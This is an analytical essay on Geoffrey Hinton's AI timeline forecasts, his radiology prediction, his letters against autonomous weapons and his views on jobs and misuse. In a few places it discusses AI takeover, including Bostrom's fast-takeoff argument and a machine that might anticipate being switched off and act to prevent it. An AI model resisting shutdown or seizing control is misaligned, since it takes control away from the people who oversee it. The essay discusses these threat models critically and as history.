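Hinton's "no sooner than 2070" put the earliest date 55 years away, which was late by the standards of the field. At the same conference, Bostrom cited a survey of leading AI experts, which the Royal Society's report summarises as half of them believing that human-level machine intelligence could arrive by 2050. In the version that Vincent Müller and Bostrom published, researchers estimated when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer among the most-cited researchers who replied was a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070, the earliest date Hinton thought possible.

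The date also seems odd given the previous day's interview. If computers were to have common sense by 2025, it is unclear why AI would take another 45 years. Part of the explanation is that human-level AI also has to see, move and act in the world, and a program that understands a story about a bus shelter may be unable to find one. Khatchadourian also does not say exactly what Hinton meant by "AI". If Hinton meant the superintelligent machines that Bostrom had been discussing, he would naturally have expected them later than a system that only matches people.

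Hinton said in his keynote that, in terms of resources, computers were still "a few orders of magnitude" away from human-level understanding of documents. If that meant a factor of a thousand, and the available computing power doubled every two years, the gap would close in twenty years, in about 2035. By 2070, computing power would have grown almost 200 million-fold at the same rate, which is far more than a few orders of magnitude. So Hinton must have thought that human-level AI needed a good deal more than bigger machines running the existing methods.

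He may also not have thought very hard about the date. Three years earlier he had taught his students that the long-term future of neural networks was "a total mystery", which is hard to reconcile with a confident "no sooner than". He gave 2070 in informal conversation, and it shouldn't be read as a calculated forecast. Still, it lends some support to his 2023 recollection that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer.

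### Justification or confession

Over these two days, Hinton said that human-level AI was at least half a century away, that governments would misuse AI, and that people probably could not control it once it was more intelligent than they were. He intended to continue his research.

The predictions about misuse and control can both be true if they apply at different times. They seem to conflict because a dictator cannot terrorize a population with a machine that the dictator cannot control. But governments can use AI as a tool for as long as it is weaker than they are, which on Hinton's timeline meant for several decades, and they may lose control of it after that. They might even lose control sooner by putting it in charge of the police and the army.

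The long timeline seems to excuse Hinton from worrying about control only if the problem can be solved. He would be 122 in 2070, and researchers not yet born would have decades to work on it. But if control really is hopeless, fifty years of preparation will achieve nothing, and the people who bring the machines nearer are also hastening a disaster. So Hinton could take comfort from the date only if he was less hopeless about control than he said.

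The long timeline does not address misuse. By Hinton's own account, the NSA was already abusing the technology and would abuse it more as it improved, and he was one of the people improving it. In the 1980s he had responded to a similar problem by refusing the Pentagon's money. That would no longer work, because Google was paying him and the NSA could use his work without funding it.

His four positions are logically consistent. Three are predictions and the fourth is a plan, which contradicts them only if we add a principle, such as that nobody should help to make something that will probably do great harm. Many people accept a principle like that, and the "usual arguments" that Hinton said he could give were presumably the well-known replies to it. One is that AI would help doctors and teachers, and the good might outweigh the harm. Another is that somebody else would do the work if he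 did not, so giving up his life's work would achieve little. He used the second argument himself in 2025, when he told Zhao that without him AI might have arrived "a week or two" later.

It is a respectable argument, but Hinton chose not to use it in 2015. He mentioned that such arguments existed, then said the truth was something else. This is the best reason to read his answer as a confession rather than a justification, which would give a reason that should persuade others that his work was right. Hinton gave a motive, described it as people describe a temptation ("too sweet"), and did not say that discovery was worth the terror he had just predicted.

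A more charitable reading is that he believed in curiosity as a principle. He had praised curiosity-driven research from the platform that day, and many scientists hold that finding things out is good in itself and that society should decide what to do with the results. That argument is weaker for someone who expects society to use the results to terrorize people. He may also have been trying to be polite. Bostrom had asked a blunt moral question at the end of a long day with other people listening, and a rueful joke was a way to avoid a serious answer. Hinton jokes a lot, often at his own expense.

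But the joke made sense only if Hinton had something to confess. In May 2015 he knew the criticisms of his work, thought much of what they said was true, and told a critic that he was carrying on because he enjoyed it. He expressed no guilt about this at the time, and has expressed none since when discussing his regrets. When he told Zhao that he had expected AI to do mostly good, he was talking about when he started in the field, more than forty years before he met Bostrom at the Royal Society.

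## Why he expected human-level AI to be decades away, 2015 to 2019

In the conversation with Bostrom that The New Yorker printed, Hinton gave no reason for expecting AI "no sooner than 2070". He gave one ten months later, in March 2016, when Maclean's interviewed him about AlphaGo, the program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that had just beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Asked what might come next, Hinton said human-level AI would have to wait for much larger networks.

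### The synapse argument

Hinton told Maclean's that the brain keeps all its knowledge in its synapses, and that a person has about 1,000 trillion of them. The biggest neural networks of 2016 had about a billion parameters, about a millionth as many. He believed AI would not reach human-level abilities until it had as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

He did not calculate a date from this gap. A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, so the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

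| Time per doubling | Time for twenty doublings | Parameters match synapses in |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 40 years | 2056 |
| One year | 20 years | 2036 |
| Six months | 10 years | 2026 |

Chip makers had doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the 1970s. A forecaster who expected networks to grow only as fast as the hardware would have predicted 2056, which is roughly comparable to Hinton's 2070.

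Networks grew much faster than that, because companies spent more on each one and trained it on thousands of chips at once. GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters. That is about seven and a half doublings in 50 months, or one every six to seven months, and at that pace networks would match the brain in size in 2027. But growth slowed. In October 2023, Hinton put the biggest chatbots at about a trillion parameters, less than six times the size of GPT-3. By then he had also cut his figure for the brain to a tenth of the one he gave Maclean's. With that smaller figure, networks that doubled in size every two years would match the brain in 2049 instead of 2056.

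These dates all rely on parameter count, which is a poor guide to what a network can do. In January 2017, ten months after the Maclean's interview, Hinton and several colleagues at Google described a language network with up to 137 billion parameters. The network used only a small fraction of its parameters for any one word, which kept the computation manageable. Measured in doublings, it had covered more than a third of the way to the size of the brain in those ten months. It translated well, but it was clearly not a third of the way to human-level AI.

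The amount of training matters as much as size. In 2022 DeepMind trained a language model with 70 billion parameters that did better than its earlier model with 280 billion, because the smaller one was trained on more than four times as much text. The brain has a huge number of connections but very little experience. Someone aged 60 has lived for about 1.9 billion seconds, so on Hinton's 2016 figure they have about half a million synapses for every second of their life. GPT-3 was trained on so much text that a person reading for eight hours a day would need about 5,000 years to read it. A network trained on that much text may need far fewer connections than a person to store as much knowledge.

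Hinton told Maclean's that AI would need as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but he did not say that this many would be enough. Size alone isn't sufficient, since an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. His requirement therefore sets an earliest date for human-level AI and leaves open how much later it might come. It is also unclear whether one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. In December 2018 he told VentureBeat that the brain changes its synapses at many different timescales, and so can keep a memory of what has just happened, while the weights of an artificial network change only slowly. If so, a synapse may do more than a parameter, and even 10^15 parameters might be too few.

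### What the brain could do and networks couldn't

Energy use was another reason Hinton thought there was a long way to go. He told Maclean's that Lee Sedol's brain was probably using about 30 watts during the match, and that he wouldn't be surprised if AlphaGo was using hundreds of kilowatts. If the true figure was 300 kilowatts, AlphaGo used 10,000 times as much power as Lee's brain, and it could only play Go. Hinton guessed that "high-quality common sense" would take much bigger networks. If power use rises in proportion to the number of parameters, a network a million times larger than one that draws 300 kilowatts would draw 300 gigawatts, more than half of the average electricity demand of the United States. This exaggerates the problem, because chips become more efficient and AlphaGo used much of its power to search through possible moves, but it shows why he called hardware "crucial".

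Networks also needed far too many examples. In a Gigaom interview of January 2017, *Four Questions For*, Hinton said that nobody had yet got neural networks to generalise well from small amounts of data. He suspected that the solution might require "radical changes in the types of neuron we use". DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, for example, took about 700,000 training steps of 4,096 board positions each to beat people at a game such as chess, VentureBeat reports. At a thousand positions a day, a person would need almost 8,000 years to study that many, nearly 2.9 billion in total.

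Programs like AlphaZero learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries things and receives a reward when they work. Hinton complained to VentureBeat that the reward is a "very wimpy signal" for training a system with millions or trillions of parameters. A win or a loss at the end of a long game carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show which moves were good. A program can make up for this by playing an enormous number of games, and Hinton said that many of the impressive demonstrations relied on vast amounts of computation in this way. He said that this direction "doesn't really appeal to me" and that he wanted "better insights".

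Hinton himself suggested copying a large company. The chief executive learns once a quarter whether the firm made a profit, which is not much information for training the whole staff. But if the chief executive sets a goal for each vice president, and the vice presidents set goals for the people below them, everybody gets frequent feedback on something they can influence. Even a badly chosen goal teaches a vice president how to do something that may be useful later. The difficulty is finding a way for the parts of such a system to communicate goals to one another. Hinton compared this to a sheepdog that has sheepdogs of its own and must find a way to pass on the shepherd's signals.

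His doubts extended to backpropagation, the method that had made him famous. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he told Axios in September 2017 (quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*, 2017). He said AI would probably need entirely new methods to make major progress, and that the future depended on "some graduate student who is deeply suspicious of everything I have said". Other scientists at the same conference thought backpropagation still had a central role. Two weeks later, MIT Technology Review (2017) pointed out that nearly every well-known advance in AI depended on this one idea from the 1980s.

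Hinton still believed in neural networks. In a public conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, which VoiceTube transcribes, he said that there were probably many ways to learn the strengths of connections, that the brain used one of them, and that he had never doubted that AI needed some such method. But he doubted that researchers had found the best one. A child learns what a cow is from a few cows, using very little power. If the brain does this with a better learning method than backpropagation, researchers who want to build human-level AI may have to discover that method first, and not just build bigger computers.

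This was reasonable to believe in 2017, but the next few years of progress came from more computation and the old method, backpropagation, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 also used the Transformer, a design Hinton had praised to VentureBeat in 2018 because it lets a group of neurons send its results to the particular groups that can use them. He also expected future AI to learn mostly from unlabelled data, as people do, and language models learn mainly in this way. This gives them plenty of information to learn from. A model that chooses the next word from a list of 50,000 can get up to about 16 bits from each word it reads, and so thousands of bits from a page.

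### The five-year rule

When Maclean's asked for a timeline, Hinton answered, "More than five years." He refused to predict further ahead, "because I don't think we can see much beyond five years". He had taught his students about this "fog of progress" in 2012, and in 2016 he cited the IBM chief Thomas Watson, who allegedly predicted a world market for five computers. That is an odd example for someone with a long timeline, because Watson's supposed mistake was to expect too little.

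The table lists what Hinton said about human-level AI in these years.

| Date | What he said | What it was about | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | "No sooner than 2070" | "AI", not further defined | The New Yorker |
| March 2016 | "More than five years" | Networks as large as the brain, with human-level abilities | Maclean's |
| March 2016 | "Pretty confident" that it would not happen within five years, "fairly confident" that he would not have to deal with it | AI making people and their labour obsolete | Maclean's |
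| January 2017 | "Probably not", but "I would not rule it out" | Autonomous agents at human level in perception, language, reasoning and motor control, within his lifetime | *Four Questions For* |
| December 2018 | Not a "single robot" that is "suddenly going to be smarter than you" | How AI will come to match people | VentureBeat |

Hinton's 2015 and 2017 answers are inconsistent. In 2015 he said "no sooner than 2070", which put human-level AI beyond his lifetime, but by January 2017 he would not rule out living to see it. He was 69 then and could expect to live into the 2030s, so his "probably not" is compatible with 2040 or with 2100. Either he had become less confident in the twenty months between the two answers, or he was more careful in a published interview than in conversation. The reason he gave Gigaom supports the first explanation. He said that ten years earlier most people in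 AI would have been very confident that a neural network could never learn to translate from raw examples alone, and now that method worked best.

The five-year rule can never give more than five years' notice, because a forecaster who can see five years ahead will say "more than five years" every year until human-level AI is five years away. Someone equally unsure about the distant future can still give a probability. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, told The New Yorker in 2015 that there was a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 10% chance that it would never arrive. A government could plan with these numbers, even though they are only informed guesses.

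In 2018 Hinton thought the phrase "artificial general intelligence" made people imagine one machine that overtakes them all at once. He expected AI systems such as Google Assistant to take over more and more routine tasks instead, each with little knowledge outside its own job. If you took a system that was very good at driving and sent it on its first date, he told VentureBeat, "I think it would be a disaster."

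This picture is reassuring because people can learn from the mistakes of weak systems before strong ones arrive. Bostrom argued that progress could instead look slow and harmless until just before it produced something far more intelligent than people. He imagined researchers working for decades to get from the intelligence of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee, and then to that of a "village idiot". The step from there to genius might be very short, because the brains of the village idiot and the genius are almost identical.

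### Rutherford and Szilard

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, thought that a distant date was no reason to wait, and he explained why to The New Yorker with a story from physics. Ernest Rutherford had shown that atoms contain vast amounts of energy, but in 1933 he said that anyone who expected a source of power from them was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell accepted that AI needed more breakthroughs, but he said that "as Szilard illustrated, those can happen overnight".

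The same article gives an example from AI. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things for a machine to do and would take at least another twenty years of basic research. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the network didn't understand what it saw, but his twenty-year estimate was for describing images, which the network could now do.

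Even if human-level AI is probably decades away, there can be a substantial chance that it comes much sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs one more breakthrough, and that each year there is a 3% chance that somebody makes it. The average wait is then 33 years, but there is a 26% chance that the breakthrough comes within ten years (1 − 0.97^10). Few people would ignore a one-in-four chance of something that might end human control of the world.

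Russell's argument applies especially well to Hinton because Hinton told Axios that AI needed an idea that some graduate student had yet to have. If AI had only needed bigger networks, a forecaster could have roughly estimated the date by extrapolating their growth. But no trend predicts when a student will have a new idea, and it might have come soon. Hinton's belief in missing insights was a reason to be uncertain about the date, and he was wrong to treat it as a reason to be confident that human-level AI was far off.

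Szilard's story does not prove quite as much as Russell wanted. Famous cases in which the sceptic was wrong are easier to remember than the many promised breakthroughs that never came. Szilard's idea also took twelve years to become a bomb, because it needed the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and then an enormous wartime project. A government that ignored him in 1933 still had time to think. Waiting is safe only if the warning comes early enough to prepare. Bostrom worried that working out how to control a superintelligent machine would take longer than building one, in which case five years' notice would be too short.

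Hinton told Maclean's that people should "definitely be thinking about" the possibility that AI would make them obsolete, though he did not expect it to be his own problem.

### AlphaGo and the radiologists

AlphaGo had come sooner than Hinton expected. In 2014, according to Maclean's, experts commonly thought a program would need at least another decade to beat a top player. The obstacle was the number of possible moves. A typical Go position allows about 250, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 3.9 billion sequences (250^4). Strong human players sense which moves are worth considering. Hinton explained that AlphaGo's neural network gave the program the same kind of intuition, and that people had thought computers couldn't have it. If the network picks out five promising moves at each step, only 625 sequences remain (5^4), so the program can look much further ahead.

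Hinton said that if asked in 2014 whether a really good team could succeed by pushing hard for a year, he would have answered "probably not, but maybe." He was surprised that DeepMind did it so quickly. His forecast would have covered only a year or two, well within the five years he thought he could foresee, and he would still have thought the wrong outcome more likely.

In the same year he made the opposite mistake about medicine. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a 2016 conference in Toronto called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Data Skeptic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than they did in five years, although "it might be ten". He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff and hasn't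 yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans was there, and recalls that Sutton and Yoshua Bengio were on stage with Hinton and that nobody pushed back. Gans found the argument compelling himself. (In an article of May 2023, Gans put the remark in 2017, but his later account and the others agree on 2016.)

Ten years later, the number of radiologists working in the United States had grown by about 10%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, and employers could not find enough of them. Radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025. Gans reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year.

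Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would do the diagnostic part of the job, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise but came true only in part, because most AI models in use look for one kind of problem in one kind of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. The advice also depended on insurance, regulation and what radiologists do all day, which Hinton knew little about. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. If AI did all of it, hospitals could do the same work with two thirds as many radiologists, but they would need the original number again if the remaining work grew by half.

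In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton explained the error in his forecast about radiologists. He said that demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when AI makes them quicker and cheaper to read. He also said that his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and so had found a job that consisted entirely of interpreting scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and calls his forecast "way early". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he thinks he was off by a factor of about three, which would change the forecast from five years to fifteen and move the date to 2031.

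Other parts of his defence are weaker. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). But advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if AI is going to take over most of the job. In the 2026 interview he remembered the remark as "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement. He may have said the same thing at a hospital, but the version people quote was filmed at a conference.

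The forecast may have done some harm. A doctor writing in The New Republic eight years later knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions, and by then some hospitals had months of scans waiting. The advice could matter so quickly because training is long. An American student who started medical school in 2016 would have qualified as a radiologist in about 2025 or 2026, at the far end of Hinton's range. Hinton had also broken his own rule by talking about ten years, since he told Maclean's the same year that nobody could see past five.

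Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has used the radiology forecast as a cautionary tale about predictions of mass unemployment, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*. Speaking about Hinton in September 2026, he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Hinton's reply the next month, reported by Constantin (2026) in *'We're creating alien beings'*, was about a different forecast, his 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

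Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, is right about radiology but wrong about the rest of the record. Hinton's 2015 forecast to the *Guardian* about conversation and common sense held up well. His "more than five years" was also correct, though very safe. When he was wrong about what AI would be able to do, as with Go, he had usually expected too little. He was too optimistic about how quickly hospitals would change, but that is a poor reason to think he exaggerates AI's abilities.

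His longest forecasts already look much too cautious. By December 2026 the best AI systems matched or outdid most people at a wide range of language and reasoning work, covering two of the four abilities in his Gigaom definition, although robots still had much worse motor control than people. No company is known to have trained a network with close to 10^15 parameters, so Hinton was wrong to think that AI would have to be as big as the brain before it could do most of what he was waiting for.

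## The dangers he did warn about, 2015 to 2019

Hinton worried about autonomous weapons even though he believed human-level AI was decades away. In January 2017 he won a science prize from the BBVA Foundation in Spain, and he told its interviewer that autonomous weapons were already possible and "a real danger". His example, in BBVA's *Geoff Hinton*, was a leader like Hitler commanding "big fleets of small autonomous drones". He wanted new agreements like the Geneva Conventions to limit the use of such weapons. He thought it would be a long time before anyone needed to worry about more intelligent machines taking over.

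He gave Gigaom much the same answer that month. When the *Four Questions For* interviewer asked what there was to fear from true AI, Hinton called a takeover by evil robots a "popular fantasy" and said it did not worry him much. He was much more worried about what people like Hitler or Mussolini might do with armies of intelligent robots.

"Popular fantasy" is a stronger dismissal than anything Hinton is known to have said in 2015. The phrase could be read as dismissing only evil robots, and not the takeover he describes today, which requires no malice, only a system for which control is useful in whatever it is doing. But he didn't mention that kind of takeover, though the question gave him the chance and he had doubted in 2015 that people could control a more intelligent AI. Someone who knew only his January 2017 interviews would have concluded that he found the whole idea of an AI takeover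 silly.

He did not explain to either interviewer what a dictator gains from a weapon that chooses its own targets. Much of the gain is probably obedience. A government with 10,000 remotely piloted drones needs thousands of pilots, and some of them may refuse to fire on a crowd in their own capital. If the drones pick the targets, a few dozen loyal technicians may be enough.

### Four letters about weapons

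Hinton signed his first public letter against autonomous weapons in October 2013, seven months after he joined Google. The letter, *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (2013), had 272 signatures and came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists. It mainly argued that the weapons would be too stupid to follow the laws of war, which require soldiers to identify targets accurately and use no more force than the situation justifies, and that there was no scientific evidence a robot could do either. It also warned that armed machines from different countries might interact in unexpected ways and start or escalate a conflict.

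A July 2015 letter, which Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* reprints with Hinton's name among the signatories, makes almost the opposite argument. It predicts that autonomous weapons, which it calls "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", will work within years rather than decades. It argues that, unlike nuclear weapons, an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description needs no expensive or hard-to-get materials, so any major military power could mass-produce it, and copies would eventually reach terrorists and warlords through the black market.

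As AI improves, the 2013 objection becomes weaker, because a drone that can tell a soldier from a farmer is less likely to kill the farmer, but the 2015 objection becomes stronger, because a dictator who wants to kill the members of one ethnic group needs drones that can tell people apart. Hinton's references to Hitler and Mussolini suggest that he mainly feared weapons that worked. His own research was helping to make them work, since the same methods that name the objects in a photograph can pick out a person from the air.

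In May 2015 he ranked NSA surveillance above killer robots. By 2017 he was bringing up weapons first, and he signed two more letters that year. The August letter, from the founders of AI and robotics companies, went to the United Nations, where a group of government experts had been due to discuss the weapons the next day. That meeting was cancelled because a few countries had not paid their contributions.

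Hinton probably signed the August letter, though accounts differ. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) lists him among its signatories as the founder of DNNresearch, the company that he and his two students had sold to Google, and Data Center Knowledge also reported that he signed. Stop Killer Robots' *2024 Nobel laureate in Physics raises concerns about killer robots* lists his other three signatures but not this one, and the Daily Telegraph wrote at the time only that he had signed a similar petition. The list of signatories is better evidence than an omission elsewhere. The Telegraph also reported that he had written to Britain's Ministry of Defence about the matter and received a reply.

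In November 2017 Hinton and four co-authors asked Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, to make Canada the twentieth country to support a ban on weaponizing AI (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017, *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*). More than 650 other people signed the appeal. Hinton gave the press a sentence saying that AI can improve people's lives but that researchers "need to push for positive applications of technology" by supporting a ban. ICRAC had printed the same sentence, word for word, under his name four years earlier.

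| Date | What the letter asked for | How it listed Hinton | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | A ban on developing and deploying weapons that decide for themselves to use force | Professor at Toronto | ICRAC |
| July 2015 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" | Toronto and Google | Portside |
| August 2017 | Protection from the weapons, with no mention of a ban | Founder of DNNresearch | Future of Life Institute |
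| November 2017 | Canadian support for a ban and a new treaty | Engineering Fellow at Google, adviser to the Vector Institute | Kerr and colleagues |

Hinton spoke out about weapons despite his job at Google. He first signed as a Toronto professor and later used his Google title in a letter to a head of government.

### Whether a treaty would work

In Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers, Hinton said that the world should treat weapons that kill without a person in the loop as it treats chemical weapons. He did not expect a moratorium on the research. Nobody had managed one for nerve agents either, he said, but international mechanisms had stopped countries from using them widely. (The Chemical Weapons Convention does forbid its members to develop nerve agents, but Britain accused Russia earlier that year of having done so.)

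The comparison with chemical weapons gives reason to hope that countries would respect a ban on autonomous weapons, but compliance would be harder to verify. Inspectors can look for nerve agent factories and the chemicals they use. A drone that waits for a pilot's permission to fire may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. A ban would also be hard to enforce because the weapons need no rare materials, as noted in the 2015 letter.

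Hitler and Mussolini are awkward examples for someone who wants a treaty. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of poison gas in war, but Mussolini's air force dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935. Hitler's army had nerve agents but never used them in battle, probably in part because it expected the Allies to retaliate in kind. Meanwhile, his regime murdered millions in gas chambers. Weapons bans have protected people who can retaliate much better than people who can't, and a particular concern in the 2015 letter was governments that turn the weapons on their own populations.

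A treaty could still keep the weapons scarce. Kerr and colleagues reminded Trudeau of the Ottawa Treaty against landmines, which a Canadian foreign minister had called for in 1996. Although landmines are cheap and easy to make, as the drones would be, more than 160 countries gave them up. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they would leave. Progress on autonomous weapons has been slower. According to Stop Killer Robots, the UN adopted its first resolution on them in 2023, ten years after Hinton's first letter, and in 2024 the campaign was still asking for a treaty.

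### Google's contract with the Pentagon

While Hinton was signing letters to governments, Google was working for the Pentagon on Project Maven. The project used machine learning to label buildings and other objects in drone video, which helped Air Force analysts identify targets. According to The Intercept (2019), Google's part began in late 2017 and stayed secret for months, so Hinton may not have known about it when he signed the appeal to Trudeau.

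Maven did not meet the 2015 letter's definition of an autonomous weapon. The letter excluded remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions, and Maven's software passed its labels to a human analyst. A Google executive could therefore have signed all four letters and defended the contract without contradicting himself. The technical difference is smaller than the legal one, because software that finds a target for an analyst could also find it for a missile.

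Hinton's older objection to doing any work for the American military did cover Maven. The New York Times article *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (2018) described him in May of that year as "open about his reluctance to work for the United States government", and traced this to his departure for Canada in the 1980s. He could get away from Pentagon money in 1987 by changing jobs, but thirty years later his employer, Google, was taking it.

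The same article reports that Jeff Dean, who ran all of Google's AI work, had signed a letter against autonomous weapons, as had Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. DeepMind also assured its staff that it had no part in Maven. Opposing autonomous weapons was a safe position at Google, since Hinton's most senior colleagues held it too, but it took more nerve to oppose a contract that the company had already signed. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recalls that hundreds of employees signed a protest letter, that the leadership at first resisted, and that several people resigned.

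The protesters won for a while. Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, and less than a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, as the Center for Public Integrity reported. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) records that Google dropped that promise in February 2025, and Nolan describes a new Pentagon contract in 2026 that employees seem to have little power to stop. This supports Hinton's preference for international agreements, since a company can drop its own rule whenever it likes, while countries usually have to give notice before leaving a treaty.

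### Jobs, taxes and elections

Hinton worried less about unemployment, and when interviewers raised it he blamed politics. He told Gigaom that mechanical diggers and cash machines had got rid of a lot of tedious jobs, and that very few people wished those machines had never been introduced. In a fair political system, he said, everyone would welcome a technology that raised productivity, because it would allow everyone to be better off. He made the same point to BBVA and, more bluntly, to Ford. He told Ford that technology had nothing to do with whether society would share the gains fairly or give them all to the richest 1% and "treat the rest of the people like dirt".

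His remedies were conventional for the left. He told Ford that a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not, was "a very sensible idea". He wanted governments to set things up so that people who act in their own interest also help everybody else, and thought high taxes were one way to do it. He said he had moved to Canada because its taxes were higher, though he had also given military funding and Ronald Reagan as reasons.

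The argument depends heavily on what happens to the people who lose their jobs. Suppose a firm pays ten clerks $40,000 each, and a program that costs $50,000 a year can do the work of five of them. The firm saves $150,000. If the government taxed away the whole saving and gave it to the five clerks, each would get $30,000, which is $10,000 less than before. They would be better off only if they could earn more than $10,000 doing something else, or if they valued the free time that much. If displaced workers can find other useful work, as they usually could after earlier inventions, everybody can gain. If AI can do that other work as well, whether everybody can gain depends on how much AI lowers prices.

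Hinton's example of cash machines is better than he may have realised. The machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers in the United States kept rising for decades. Demand for radiologists held up for a similar reason, contrary to his forecast.

It is harder to accept that the problem has nothing to do with technology, because the machines Hinton was building could affect the political system he wanted to fix. Workers have won much of their share of past gains because employers needed them and could not operate if they went on strike. A technology that replaced most workers would weaken the people with the strongest interest in sharing the gains, just when there was most to share.

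In the Ford interview he also worried about the use of AI to manipulate voters. His example was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Hinton pointed out that Robert Mercer, who had set it up, was "a machine learning person", and said the firm had done a lot of damage. How many votes it changed, if any, is disputed. When Ford asked about regulation, Hinton wanted "lots of regulation" but said he was not an expert and had little to offer on what it should contain.

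He also did not expect any country to use a lead in AI well. He told Ford that Britain and America had both behaved badly when they were dominant, and that he did not expect the Chinese to do better. Yet he thought countries would be "crazy" not to keep up, and that more investment was common sense. Arms races start when each country has a good reason to keep up with the others, and as a result all of them get the dangerous technology sooner.

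### The backhoe

Hinton made his fullest argument for blaming politics in March 2016. Maclean's raised the popular fear that AI would become better than people and dominate them, and asked him whether it was preposterous to be afraid of deep learning. He listed some of its uses, from image search to genomics, and then compared it to a backhoe, a mechanical digger. He said a backhoe can dig up a road and save a lot of labour, and can also knock your head off, but it would be silly not to develop backhoes for that reason. Hinton said people should think of AI as "the intellectual equivalent of a backhoe", much better than they are at many things and open to misuse by evil people.

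Hinton concluded that people should mainly be asking how to improve the political system so that nobody can put AI to bad uses, rather than how to "cripple this technology" to make it harmless.

The comparison works well for a tool that a person controls. A backhoe moves only when its driver pulls a lever. If it kills someone, the police know whom to look for, and society can license drivers and prosecute offenders while other people keep using backhoes. Face recognition used by a secret police force is a danger of this kind, and it is less dangerous in a country with independent courts than in a dictatorship.

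Even for tools, though, Hinton's choice between crippling the technology and reforming politics leaves out safety features. Manufacturers fit diggers with reversing alarms and with cabs that protect the driver if the machine rolls over, and neither makes the digger worse at digging. A political system in which nobody can misuse a powerful technology would also be very hard to achieve. Hinton himself had told Bostrom ten months earlier that political systems would use AI to terrorize people.

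The backhoe comparison fails for a system with aims of its own, which was the case Maclean's had asked about. A backhoe is far stronger than its driver, but the driver stays in charge because a backhoe can't think. If AI is the intellectual equivalent of a backhoe, it will outdo people at thinking, the very ability that keeps them in charge of backhoes. Better politics might stop people from building a machine that could anticipate attempts to switch it off and had some reason to prevent them, or from building it carelessly, but it would not help much once the machine was running.

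Hinton had already acknowledged in May 2015 that people might be unable to control a more intelligent AI, when he compared them to a child who wants to control its parents. But when Maclean's asked him about domination by AI in 2016, he talked about misuse instead. He may have thought domination too remote to discuss, since he said in the same interview that he was fairly confident he would never have to deal with AI that made people obsolete. Nothing in the printed answer suggested that he doubted whether anyone could control such a system.

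Hinton had also signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter that calls for research on making AI safe as well as capable and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A longer document that accompanied the letter named the loss of control to superintelligent machines as a subject to study. The list of prominent signatories includes "Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto and Google Inc."

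Signing the letter was the closest Hinton came to endorsing work on AI takeover in a public document of those years, but it is weak evidence of what he expected to happen. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped to run the institute, circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the press exaggerated the danger, and the wording was mild enough for both. Bostrom signed it, but so did Yann LeCun and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Hinton's signature is still a little odd, because he had expressed hopelessness to Bostrom the same year. If he meant that controlling AI was hopeless, he had signed a request for research that he thought would probably fail.

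### Two threats he thought were bigger

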